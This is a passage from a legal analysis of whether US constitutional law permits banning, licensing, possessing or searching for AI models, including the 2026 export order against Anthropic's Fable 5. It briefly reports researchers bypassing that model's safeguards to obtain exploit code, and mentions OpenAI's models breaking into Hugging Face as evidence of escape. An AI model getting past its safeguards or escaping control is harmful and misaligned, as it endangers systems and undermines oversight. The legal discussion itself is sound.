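The government would reply that it is regulating a weapon, not speech. It made a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when an American charity wanted to teach two foreign terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully despite a law against giving such groups "material support". The Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to the charity, forbade communication, so intermediate scrutiny was not enough, though the government still won. A legislature that wants intermediate scrutiny would therefore do better to define banned models by what they can do through other machines, such as breaking into a computer, than by what they can tell a person.

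Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes both kinds of danger, because it covers systems capable of "undermining the U.S. government", which a model might do by attacking power stations or by persuading voters. A ban on models that can attack power stations resembles the rule against DeCSS. But courts almost never allow restrictions on speech because of its effect on readers, and a ban on models that can persuade voters would be such a restriction.

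*O'Brien* also makes it harder to attack a law over legislators' hidden motives. Some members of Congress had plainly wanted to punish protesters, but the Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law for that reason. If Congress banned a Chinese model partly because of its politics, but wrote the law entirely in terms of hacking ability, a challenger would have trouble getting a judge to consider the political motive.

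### What two rulings from 2025 add

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The Court found the law content-neutral because Congress had acted on a foreign adversary's control of the app, as the law firm Dorsey (2025) explains. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. The appeals court had upheld the law under a more demanding test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*.

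Supporters of a ban on Chinese models would cite this case. It helps them most with services that run in China, since a person who types into DeepSeek's own app sends her words there. It helps much less with open weights, because the hobbyist's model runs offline and sends nothing to anyone, and its developer cannot change her copy. To ban open weights, the government would need a different reason, such as a hidden flaw that makes the model write insecure code. The Supreme Court also said its ruling should be read narrowly.

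The case matters more for the Court's willingness to trust official predictions. The government did not have to prove that China had already misused the data. Sharp (2026) examines this deference alongside earlier national security cases, including *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Court accepted army claims about Japanese Americans that turned out to be baseless.

*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, decided five months after the TikTok case, concerned a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Adults objected that they had to identify themselves to see material they had a right to see. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, called that burden "incidental" because the law's purpose was to keep the material from children, who have no right to it. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

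A state could use the same reasoning to defend identity checks for people who download powerful models, arguing that nobody has a right to build a biological weapon and that checking everyone else's identity is a side effect. However, the Texas law concerned material that is unprotected for minors, whereas a dangerous model has the same legal status for every adult. In a Cato Institute review article named after the case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a lawyer for the losing side argues that the decision applies only to material harmful to minors, and criticises the Court for applying different tests to burdens and bans. If courts extend that distinction to models, an identity check could survive where a total ban would fail.

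### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The government can punish a publisher after publication or block publication in advance. Courts are much more suspicious of blocking it in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint, because the public never sees the text and so can't judge whether the censor was right.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which a former official had leaked. The government asked the courts to block further publication, arguing that it would harm national security. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspaper, 17 days after the first article. Its unsigned, three-paragraph opinion said that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

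All nine justices wrote separately, so the case left no agreed test. Mark and Scher use the most quoted one, which comes from an opinion by Justice Stewart that only Justice White joined. It requires proof that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Several justices also pointed out that Congress had never authorised an order blocking publication. A statute allowing courts to block the release of dangerous weights would remove that objection, but the government would still have to prove the harm.

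A trial judge found the proof sufficient in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

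While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The order was a preliminary one from a single trial judge, and no appeals court ruled on it, so it is not binding precedent. This prior restraint applied to one magazine for about six months, and it failed because somebody else had the same facts. Weights are easier to keep secret than an idea, because nobody can work out billions of numbers from public sources, but once a copy leaks, an order against the original publisher achieves just as little.

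A government lawyer could argue that the case for restraint is stronger for model weights than for Morland's article. The article's readers would still have needed uranium, factories and years of work, whereas a downloaded model can be used the same day. But the evidence of danger was far stronger in 1979, because the United States had been testing hydrogen bombs for more than 25 years. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

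Congress could avoid much of the doctrine on prior restraint by making it a crime to publish certain weights, because courts traditionally treat prosecution as punishment after the fact. Justice White, who voted for the *Times*, suggested that the newspapers might still face prosecution. A possible 20-year sentence would deter most developers as effectively as any injunction, but a defendant would get a jury trial, and the government would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

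### What film censors had to do

A licensing law is a prior restraint too, though courts tolerate it if it has proper safeguards. The leading case concerns a cinema. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state agreed that the film was harmless and that the board would have passed it, but convicted him for not asking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the system gave the censors too much power to delay. It required three things:

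- The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and must prove that the film is unprotected.
- The censor must license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- The court must then decide promptly.

Mark and Scher add a requirement, taken from other cases, that the standards for approval be clear. They believe a well-designed system for approving AI models could meet all these requirements. Schiff's MONITOR Act would have to meet them, because it would require approval before release.

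Deadlines would be the first practical difficulty, because testing a model takes weeks, while a censor can watch a film in two hours. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court over imported pictures and the court 60 days to decide. An executive order of 2 June 2026 allows up to 30 days for the voluntary review of new models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A judge might accept 30 days for a model because of the stakes and the work involved, but an open-ended wait would be much harder to defend. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that a delayed model would quickly lose its value.

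The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Mark and Scher recommend borrowing from the Food and Drug Administration, which makes a company show that a drug is safe before selling it. They also say that an AI agency would have to justify each refusal. These ideas conflict when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with a new model, because the developer would lose under the drug rule but win under *Freedman*. A statute could combine them by requiring developers to hand over their test results and then requiring the agency to go to court with evidence if it wants to block a release.

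The agency could avoid going to court if judges found its tests content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need the full *Freedman* procedure, because officials were managing crowds and not judging messages. The city still needed reasonably clear standards and a way for applicants to have a judge review its decisions. Nobody can be sure which line of cases would apply to models, which is another reason to follow Vagle's advice and include the safeguards from the start.

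### The export order against Anthropic

The closest the United States has come to licensing a model was on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to let any foreign national use either model. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. HSF Kramer says that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

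Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the publicly downloadable Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

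It was unclear whether the law allowed the order. The Commerce Department had often sent companies private letters like it about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's question is probably not an export, because the user never sees the weights or the code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis plausible and thought export law fitted weights best, since they are the technology itself.

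The same rules exempt software that its maker has published widely. Export law therefore applies most clearly to weights that a company keeps secret, and may not apply once they are public. An order like Lutnick's would not have affected the file on the hobbyist's disk.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what standards and evidence he had used and what would persuade him to lift the controls. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing. Legion dropped its suit, as Spencer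 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so no judge ruled on the controls.

If a court had treated the order as a licence for speech, the order would have failed nearly every condition that film censors have to meet.

| Safeguard | The order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | None published |
| Short, fixed time limit | Took effect the same day, with no end date |
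| Government must go to court and prove its case | No court involved; Anthropic said on the first day that it had received only spoken evidence |
| Prompt decision by a judge | None; export law also exempts such decisions from the usual way of challenging an agency |

EFF objected on much the same grounds. It argued that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when the government imposes them alone and without clear, fair standards. It noted that models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing, and it suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein, however, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

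Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and said that Congress would have to write such a process. Until it does, companies may keep settling in private. HSF Kramer advises its clients that cooperation may work better than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a company losing money every day, but cooperation leaves the constitutional question unanswered.

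### Could the hobbyist know that her model was banned?

A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague, whether or not it concerns speech, and they are stricter when it does. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to guess how to measure the risk and how much was too much.

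Sanders and Casar's summary of their superintelligence ban raises similar problems. It covers any AI system that "can easily be modified" to match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Suppose the hobbyist wants to fine-tune her 8-billion-parameter model and share the result, which might count as developing and deploying it. To find out whether she risks prison, she would have to answer several questions:

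- Which humans? Her model knows more facts than almost anyone but cannot run a small shop.
- How many tasks make a broad range?
- Easy for whom? A change that takes an expert with a data centre one afternoon might be impossible on her desktop.
- Does connecting the model to a search engine or another program count as modifying it?

She could not answer these questions by testing the model, because a test shows what it can do now and the definition depends on what someone else could modify it to do. The answers could also change, even if she did nothing, if a researcher found an easier way to fine-tune the model.

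Sanders and Casar have some good replies to the vagueness objection. The full text of the bill could define these terms or let the new agency publish a list of banned models. The bill could also require prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew her model qualified, which would protect nearly every hobbyist. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court relied partly on a knowledge requirement when it rejected a vagueness challenge to a law on drugs that closely resemble banned ones. A company that announces it is building superintelligence would also have a weak vagueness claim, because under *Holder* a person whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot object that it is vague for other people.

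A promise not to prosecute hobbyists would not be enough to make the ban constitutional. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court said it would not uphold an unconstitutional law just because the government promised to use it responsibly. The words about easy modification, as summarised, are probably too vague to support a conviction in a borderline case, but a court might still uphold the core of the ban as applied to the largest laboratories.

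Clearer definitions have drawbacks too. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold of 10^26 training operations lets a developer work out in advance whether a model is covered, but training keeps getting more efficient, so dangerous models may eventually fall below it. A list of named models would be clearest for someone who only downloads them, but anyone who fine-tuned a listed model could claim to have something new. The law would then need a rule about altered copies, and the hobbyist might again be unsure whether her model was covered.

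### How much proof of a catastrophe?

Almost any judge would accept that preventing human extinction, or a pandemic, is a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest, and Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important. The parties would dispute whether the danger is real and whether the ban would reduce it.

*Holder* is the best precedent for the government. The Supreme Court accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any help to a terrorist group frees its resources for violence. It did not require proof that the two groups in the case were about to attack anyone, or that lessons in peaceful dispute resolution had ever led to violence. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning applies to open weights, because a model could give a would-be attacker skills that he would otherwise have to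 find or pay for. The majority in *Paxton* counted *Holder* as the only free speech case in which the Court had held that a law survived strict scrutiny. That helps the government defend a ban based on national security, but suggests that any other ban would be harder to defend.

Some people doubt that judges would block a ban or licence once the danger seemed serious. *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), an essay on the export order, predicts that courts will recall the saying that the Constitution is not a suicide pact.

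On the other side, the Supreme Court said in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies linked the games to aggression, but they found only small correlations and could not prove that the games caused it. Predictions about superintelligence rest more on argument than on experiments, and experts disagree about them far more than psychologists disagreed about games.

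Supporters of a ban would answer that nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so a small probability should be enough. An old formula supports them. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court asked whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. For a world of 8 billion people, the sums are:

1 in 1,000 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

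1 in 1 million × 8 billion = 8,000 expected deaths

The problem with this reasoning is that even a one-in-a-million risk would justify a great deal. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from a one-in-a-billion risk, and a government that could ban speech on such odds could ban almost anything by describing a bad enough disaster. The *Dennis* Court used the formula to uphold prison sentences for leaders of the American Communist Party. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a much stricter test for punishing people who advocate crime, requiring that lawless action be imminent and likely. A judge today would probably require more than the *Dennis* formula does.

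Evidence about particular abilities would be much more persuasive. Researchers could, for example, ask 200 volunteers to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If 30 of the 100 with the model succeeded and 10 of the others did, a judge would have a real effect to weigh. A difference of 12 to 10 could easily be chance. Loss of control is harder to test this way. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no AI had yet demonstrated its destructive power. A court could treat the later break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as evidence that escape is possible, but hardly as proof that a catastrophe will follow.

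Judges would also compare the government's words with its conduct. In *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), which concerned the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of the company, the judge found that officials who called Anthropic a likely saboteur had kept trying to sign a contract with it. The judge concluded that the security reason was not genuine and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal appeals court reached a different result in September 2026 on a parallel blacklisting under another law, where the majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. Much may therefore depend on how closely a particular judge examines the government's reasons.

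Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why it could not rely on punishing misuse or, for biological weapons, on requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A ban that covered one model but not an equally capable one would invite the objection Anthropic raised in June. If thousands of people abroad already had the weights, a judge might reasonably question how much deleting the hobbyist's copy would improve anyone's safety.

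## Is there a right to keep and run a model at home?

No court has decided whether people have a right to keep an AI model at home. The best precedent is a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene films in their own homes. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied that ruling to AI-generated pictures. An owner could argue that a downloaded model deserves the same protection, at least if she uses it to read and write. The argument weakens as models become able to act on their own. State "right to compute" laws cannot stop a federal ban, and the owner of a banned file would probably get no compensation for it.

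### Three reels of film

Federal and state agents searched Robert Stanley's house in Atlanta for evidence of an illegal betting business. They found very little, but one agent found three reels of film in an upstairs desk drawer. The agents watched the films on Stanley's projector for about 50 minutes and then arrested him for possessing obscene matter. A jury convicted him under a Georgia law that carried a maximum sentence of five years.

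The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which in law means sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value. Georgia argued that it could therefore ban obscene films anywhere. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Justice Marshall wrote that what a man reads or watches while "sitting alone in his own house" is none of the state's business. The Court held that people have a right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, and that the government may not try to control their private thoughts. It also recognized a right to be free from most official intrusion at home.

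Georgia made two practical arguments that a government would surely repeat to defend a ban on possessing models. The first was that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. The justices saw little evidence of this, and answered that a free society should normally prevent crime through education and by punishing criminals. They added that, by Georgia's reasoning, a state could ban chemistry books because readers might use them to make homemade spirits. Georgia's second argument was that it had to punish possession because distribution is hard to prove. The justices doubted that it was, and held that even if so, the difficulty would not justify restricting what people read at home.

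A footnote limits the ruling, however. The decision does not affect laws against possessing drugs, guns or stolen goods, most of which involve no First Amendment rights. (The Court has since held that the Second Amendment protects keeping a handgun at home.) The justices also gave no opinion on a federal law against keeping material that could be used to injure the United States, and wrote that "compelling reasons may exist" for overriding the owner's right in such cases. A government lawyer defending a ban on a model that is good at hacking would probably start with that sentence.

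### Bringing it home

Later rulings confined the right almost entirely to the house. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court held that a man had no right to sell obscene booklets by post, even to adults who had a right to read them. In *United States v. Orito* and *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels* (both 1973), it let Congress ban carrying obscene films across state lines or importing them, even for private use. Justice Black, who had voted for Stanley, complained in 1971 that the right might soon belong only to someone who wrote dirty books in the attic, printed them in the basement and read them in the living room.

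A ban on downloading would therefore probably survive a challenge based on *Stanley*, because a download brings the file into the house from another state or country. The hobbyist downloaded her model before the ban, so prosecutors could charge her only with possession, where her claim is strongest. Someone who downloaded it after the ban would be in a worse position if prosecutors could prove the date.

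*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) limits the right inside the home as well. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's house, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could make possessing them a crime. Unlike Georgia, which had tried to protect Stanley's mind from his own films, Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures. The photographs were a permanent record of abuse, and Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing owners would shrink the market for such images and so reduce their production.

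A government could also argue that its ban is meant to protect other people rather than the owner's mind, as is true of every serious proposal to ban dangerous models. But the harm in *Osborne* had already happened when the photographs were taken, whereas a model's owner may never hurt anyone. The argument that banning possession shrinks the market is also weaker for open-weight models, because developers give them away, though some might publish fewer if nobody could lawfully keep them.

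### The pictures on Steven Anderegg's laptop

In October 2023, Meta reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors say he installed Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone can download, on his laptop and added components that let it draw genitals. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them depicting abuse. Prosecutors accept that the images in the charges do not show real children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor.

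Anderegg argued that he had a right both to make and to keep such images at home. In 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026).

Judge Lee's opinion, which Law.co reproduces in full, relies on *Stanley* and on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that were not obscene. The government had argued that abusers would use the images to groom children, that the images would encourage abuse and feed the market for real photographs, and that investigators could not tell the two apart. The Court rejected all three arguments but left room for the government to prove "a significantly stronger, more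 direct connection" to abuse. In *Anderegg* the government mostly repeated its old arguments without better evidence. The judges had "some misgivings" about following a precedent from a time when the technology was much cruder, but they did not think they were free to depart from it.

Prosecutors argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that once the material was inside the home, the right to receive information outweighed the government's power over commerce. By that reasoning, a hobbyist would not lose *Stanley*'s protection just because he downloaded a model from the internet.

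But the charge concerned the pictures, not the model that made them. Nobody asked the judges whether Anderegg could keep Stable Diffusion, which a court would have to decide under an American version of Britain's proposed offence of possessing an image generator. The production charge also survives, so for now Anderegg can still go to prison for making pictures he may legally keep. That is a problem for anyone claiming a right to run a model, because running a model means making things with it. The hobbyist's stories are not obscene, however, so she has a much better claim to write them than Anderegg had to make his pictures.

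The Supreme Court may yet change the law. Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, asked it for guidance in a separate opinion. He pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models, which could make the reasoning of *Osborne* relevant again. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Court to clarify the law. The government's normal 90-day deadline to ask the Court to hear the case was 23 November 2026, though a request for rehearing or an extension would have moved it. For now, the ruling binds federal trial courts in three states.

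### From a film to a model

The hobbyist's best argument is that Stanley had a right to keep his films at home even though they had little protection anywhere else. In *Reidel* the Court explained that the right to read obscene material at home does not depend on whether the First Amendment protects the material itself. A company that wants to publish weights has to persuade a judge that the weights are speech, or at least that publishing them is speech. The hobbyist could lose that argument and still claim a right to keep her copy. She uses it to read, ask questions and draft stories in private, and her questions probably reveal more about her thoughts than a film collection would. If the government answered that models might help people commit crimes, she could cite the passage in *Stanley* about chemistry books.

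But *Stanley* concerned what people read and watch, and people do not read weights directly. She could reply that they cannot watch a reel of film without a projector either. However, a model makes new text on request, so it is at least as much like the projector as the film. The comparison of weights with a CD has the same weakness. The Court never had to consider whether Georgia could ban projectors. A ban on one dangerous model would also leave her many lawful ones that could answer most of the same questions. A judge could fairly conclude that the government was restricting a tool and was not trying to control what she read.

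Some models can take actions as well as provide information, and *Stanley* does not support a right to move money or break into a computer from home. People also have no general right to keep dangerous things at home. In *Ravin v. State* (1975), Alaska's supreme court held that the right to privacy in the state's constitution lets adults keep a small amount of marijuana at home for their own use, but federal courts have not found a similar right in the US Constitution.

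American law treats the chemistry book very differently from the explosives it might describe, which makes the book a useful comparison. Federal law requires a permit to buy most explosives, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, but it punishes people for teaching bomb-making only if they intend the lesson to help with a violent crime or know that the pupil is planning one. The difference makes sense because a stock of dynamite can kill the neighbours by accident, whereas a reader has to understand the book, find the ingredients and decide to commit the crime.

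A model that only answers questions is closer to the book, even if some of its answers are dangerous. But it can teach better than a book because it can explain why a user's attempt failed, and that gives the government an argument that Georgia didn't have. A model that can break into a hospital's network after one typed instruction is closer to the dynamite, since it does the harmful work itself and its owner needs little skill. Yet even that model does nothing while it sits on a disk, and unlike dynamite, it can convey information. Its owner may use it mainly to learn about network security.

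The hobbyist's small offline model therefore seems to deserve the same treatment as a book, and a court that took *Stanley* seriously should let her keep it. The most capable models are harder to classify, because the same file can both produce text to read and take harmful actions. A legislature could forbid owners to connect a model to certain kinds of equipment but leave them free to talk to it. Supporters of a possession ban would object that an owner could break such a rule in an evening without anyone noticing, and that governments control explosives before anyone uses them for the same reason. In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for things people read. It has never had to decide whether the reasoning also fails for a file that can act.

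### A right to receive

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the case about communist propaganda in the post, might fill the gap *Stanley* leaves over downloads. Corliss Lamont had to prove only that he had a right to receive the *Peking Review*, not that he had a right to keep it at home. The Court thought people would hesitate to return a card requesting mail that officials had labelled propaganda. Justice Brennan wrote separately that a right to publish means little if nobody may receive what others publish, and Marshall cited that opinion four years later in *Stanley*.

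*Stanley* protects material that the First Amendment does not otherwise cover, but only inside the home. *Lamont* protects delivery from outside, even from a hostile country, but the *Peking Review* was ordinary political writing. To rely on *Lamont* for a download, a person would have to show that model weights are enough like a magazine. If so, even a rule requiring owners of Chinese models to register could be struck down, because registering would resemble returning the card that *Lamont* said people could not be required to send to get their mail. The government would cite *Paxton* in response, which upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites.

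### State laws on a right to compute

The federal courts may take years to settle whether people have a right to keep and run a model at home, and some state legislators have decided not to wait. Scientific American set out the federal argument in 2023, using a hypothetical national limit on the size of the models people may train or use. Supporters would call any effect on artists incidental, and opponents would reply that making text, pictures and music is a main purpose of these models.

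The Montana Legislature passed the first state law on the subject, the *Right to Compute Act*, in April 2025. Under the act, if the government limits what computing equipment or software people may own or use privately "for lawful purposes", the limit must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which the act defines as one the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. This amounts to strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to meet. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the act covers both chips and weights. A hobbyist in Montana can therefore hold her state to this test without first proving that her model is speech.

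The act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy,
- stopping conduct that deceives or defrauds the public,
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content, and
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise.

The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that preventing a pandemic justifies a ban. A separate section requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required a means of shutting the system down.

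The words "for lawful purposes" could weaken the act. If Montana made it a crime to possess a certain model, a prosecutor might argue that nobody can possess it for a lawful purpose, and the act would then protect nothing that the state chose to forbid. A judge would probably resist that reading because it makes the act pointless. In practice, the act is more likely to restrain cities and state agencies than the legislature, which could repeal it or override it with a later law. The Montana Code Annotated (2025) places the act's operative sentence in a chapter on agency actions that affect private property.

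Supporters have tried to spread the idea. *Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, describes a family whose home server or local AI system the government considers too powerful to run without special approval. They would rather punish harmful conduct than limit computing power. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts laws for conservative state legislators, has almost the same operative sentence as Montana's. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* is more critical, noting that these laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies are racing to build data centres.

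Few of the bills have got far. An Idaho measure failed to leave committee, and New Hampshire's House killed a proposed constitutional amendment. New Hampshire then considered an ordinary bill, which legislators sent for further study in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The Ohio General Assembly's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still in a House committee in March 2026, and South Carolina legislators have also introduced a bill.

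None of these laws could stop Congress from banning a model. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Montana's act also applies only to state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law. California let patients grow their own marijuana, but federal agents destroyed Diane Monson's six plants, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to ban even marijuana that people grow and use at home. A file downloaded over the internet has a far closer link to interstate commerce than Monson's plants did.

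Montana could still refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case brought partly by a Montana sheriff, the Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal programme. Federal agents would then have to enforce the ban in Montana alone, and there are too few of them to visit many hobbyists.

### Would the government have to pay?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) shows that this applies to movable goods as well as land. To keep raisin prices up, a federal programme made growers hand over part of their crop without a guaranteed payment. In one year, the share was 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them nearly $700,000. The Supreme Court held that demanding the raisins was a taking, just as taking someone's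 car would be.

An order to surrender computer chips to the government would look much like the raisin programme. If a company had to give up 100 H100s worth $25,000 each, it could claim $2.5 million. MIRI's draft would instead make owners of large clusters keep their chips in monitored facilities, where the owners could still use them for permitted work. A court would probably treat that as regulation, which seldom requires the government to pay unless it destroys most of the property's value.

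An order to delete a model is different, because the government gets nothing. The government would also rely on the contraband exception, under which it need not pay for property that it bans to protect the public. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a man had built a brewery when beer was legal, and statewide prohibition cut its value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. Similarly, in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a ban on bump stocks, which let a rifle fire much faster. Two of the three judges found no taking, partly because owners did not have to hand the devices to the state.

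The exception depends mostly on whether officials want to get rid of the property or to have it. Otherwise, a government could avoid paying for anything by banning it first. Congress could hardly have avoided paying for the Hornes' raisins by declaring them contraband and then selling them. A government that destroyed dangerous weights could rely on *Mugler*, but one that seized a company's secret weights and ran them itself would probably have to pay. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill asks officials to consider nationalising superintelligence, which could be extremely expensive.

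The dispute makes little practical difference to the hobbyist, because compensation normally equals market value and her model was free. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state owes no compensation for taking property when the owner loses no money. The version she fine-tuned on her own stories may matter a great deal to her, but a court would not award her much for it unless she could find a buyer.

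Congress could pay owners anyway, to persuade them to comply. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after it tightened its laws in 1996. A similar scheme might work for chips, but it would not work for files, because an owner could hand in her model, collect the money and keep a copy.

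## When may police search a private computer for a model?

Police normally need a warrant to search a computer in someone's home, and to get one they need evidence that points to that person and that machine. The main doubt is whether they would also need a warrant to run software that checks every computer and reports only banned models. The Supreme Court has held that some tests revealing only illegal items, such as a drug dog's sniff, are not searches. That reasoning is weak for home computers, especially if some people may lawfully have the model or if the software makes mistakes. Even with a warrant, police may be unable to read an encrypted disk, and courts disagree about whether police can force its owner to unlock it.

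### What counts as a search

The Supreme Court uses two tests to decide whether officials have carried out a search. The first comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Katz phoned in bets from a public telephone booth, and FBI agents recorded him with a device fixed to the outside. The Court held that this was a search, although the agents never entered the booth. Judges now ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

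Under the second test, officials carry out a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, regardless of how much privacy the owner expected. The Court held this in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed its movements for 28 days.

Agents who opened the hobbyist's computer in her house would be conducting a search under both tests. Even a judge who disliked the *Katz* test would probably agree. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location records from Google. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have dropped *Katz* and treated the records as the man's own "papers and effects". A file on the hobbyist's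 own disk fits those words more easily than records on Google's servers do.

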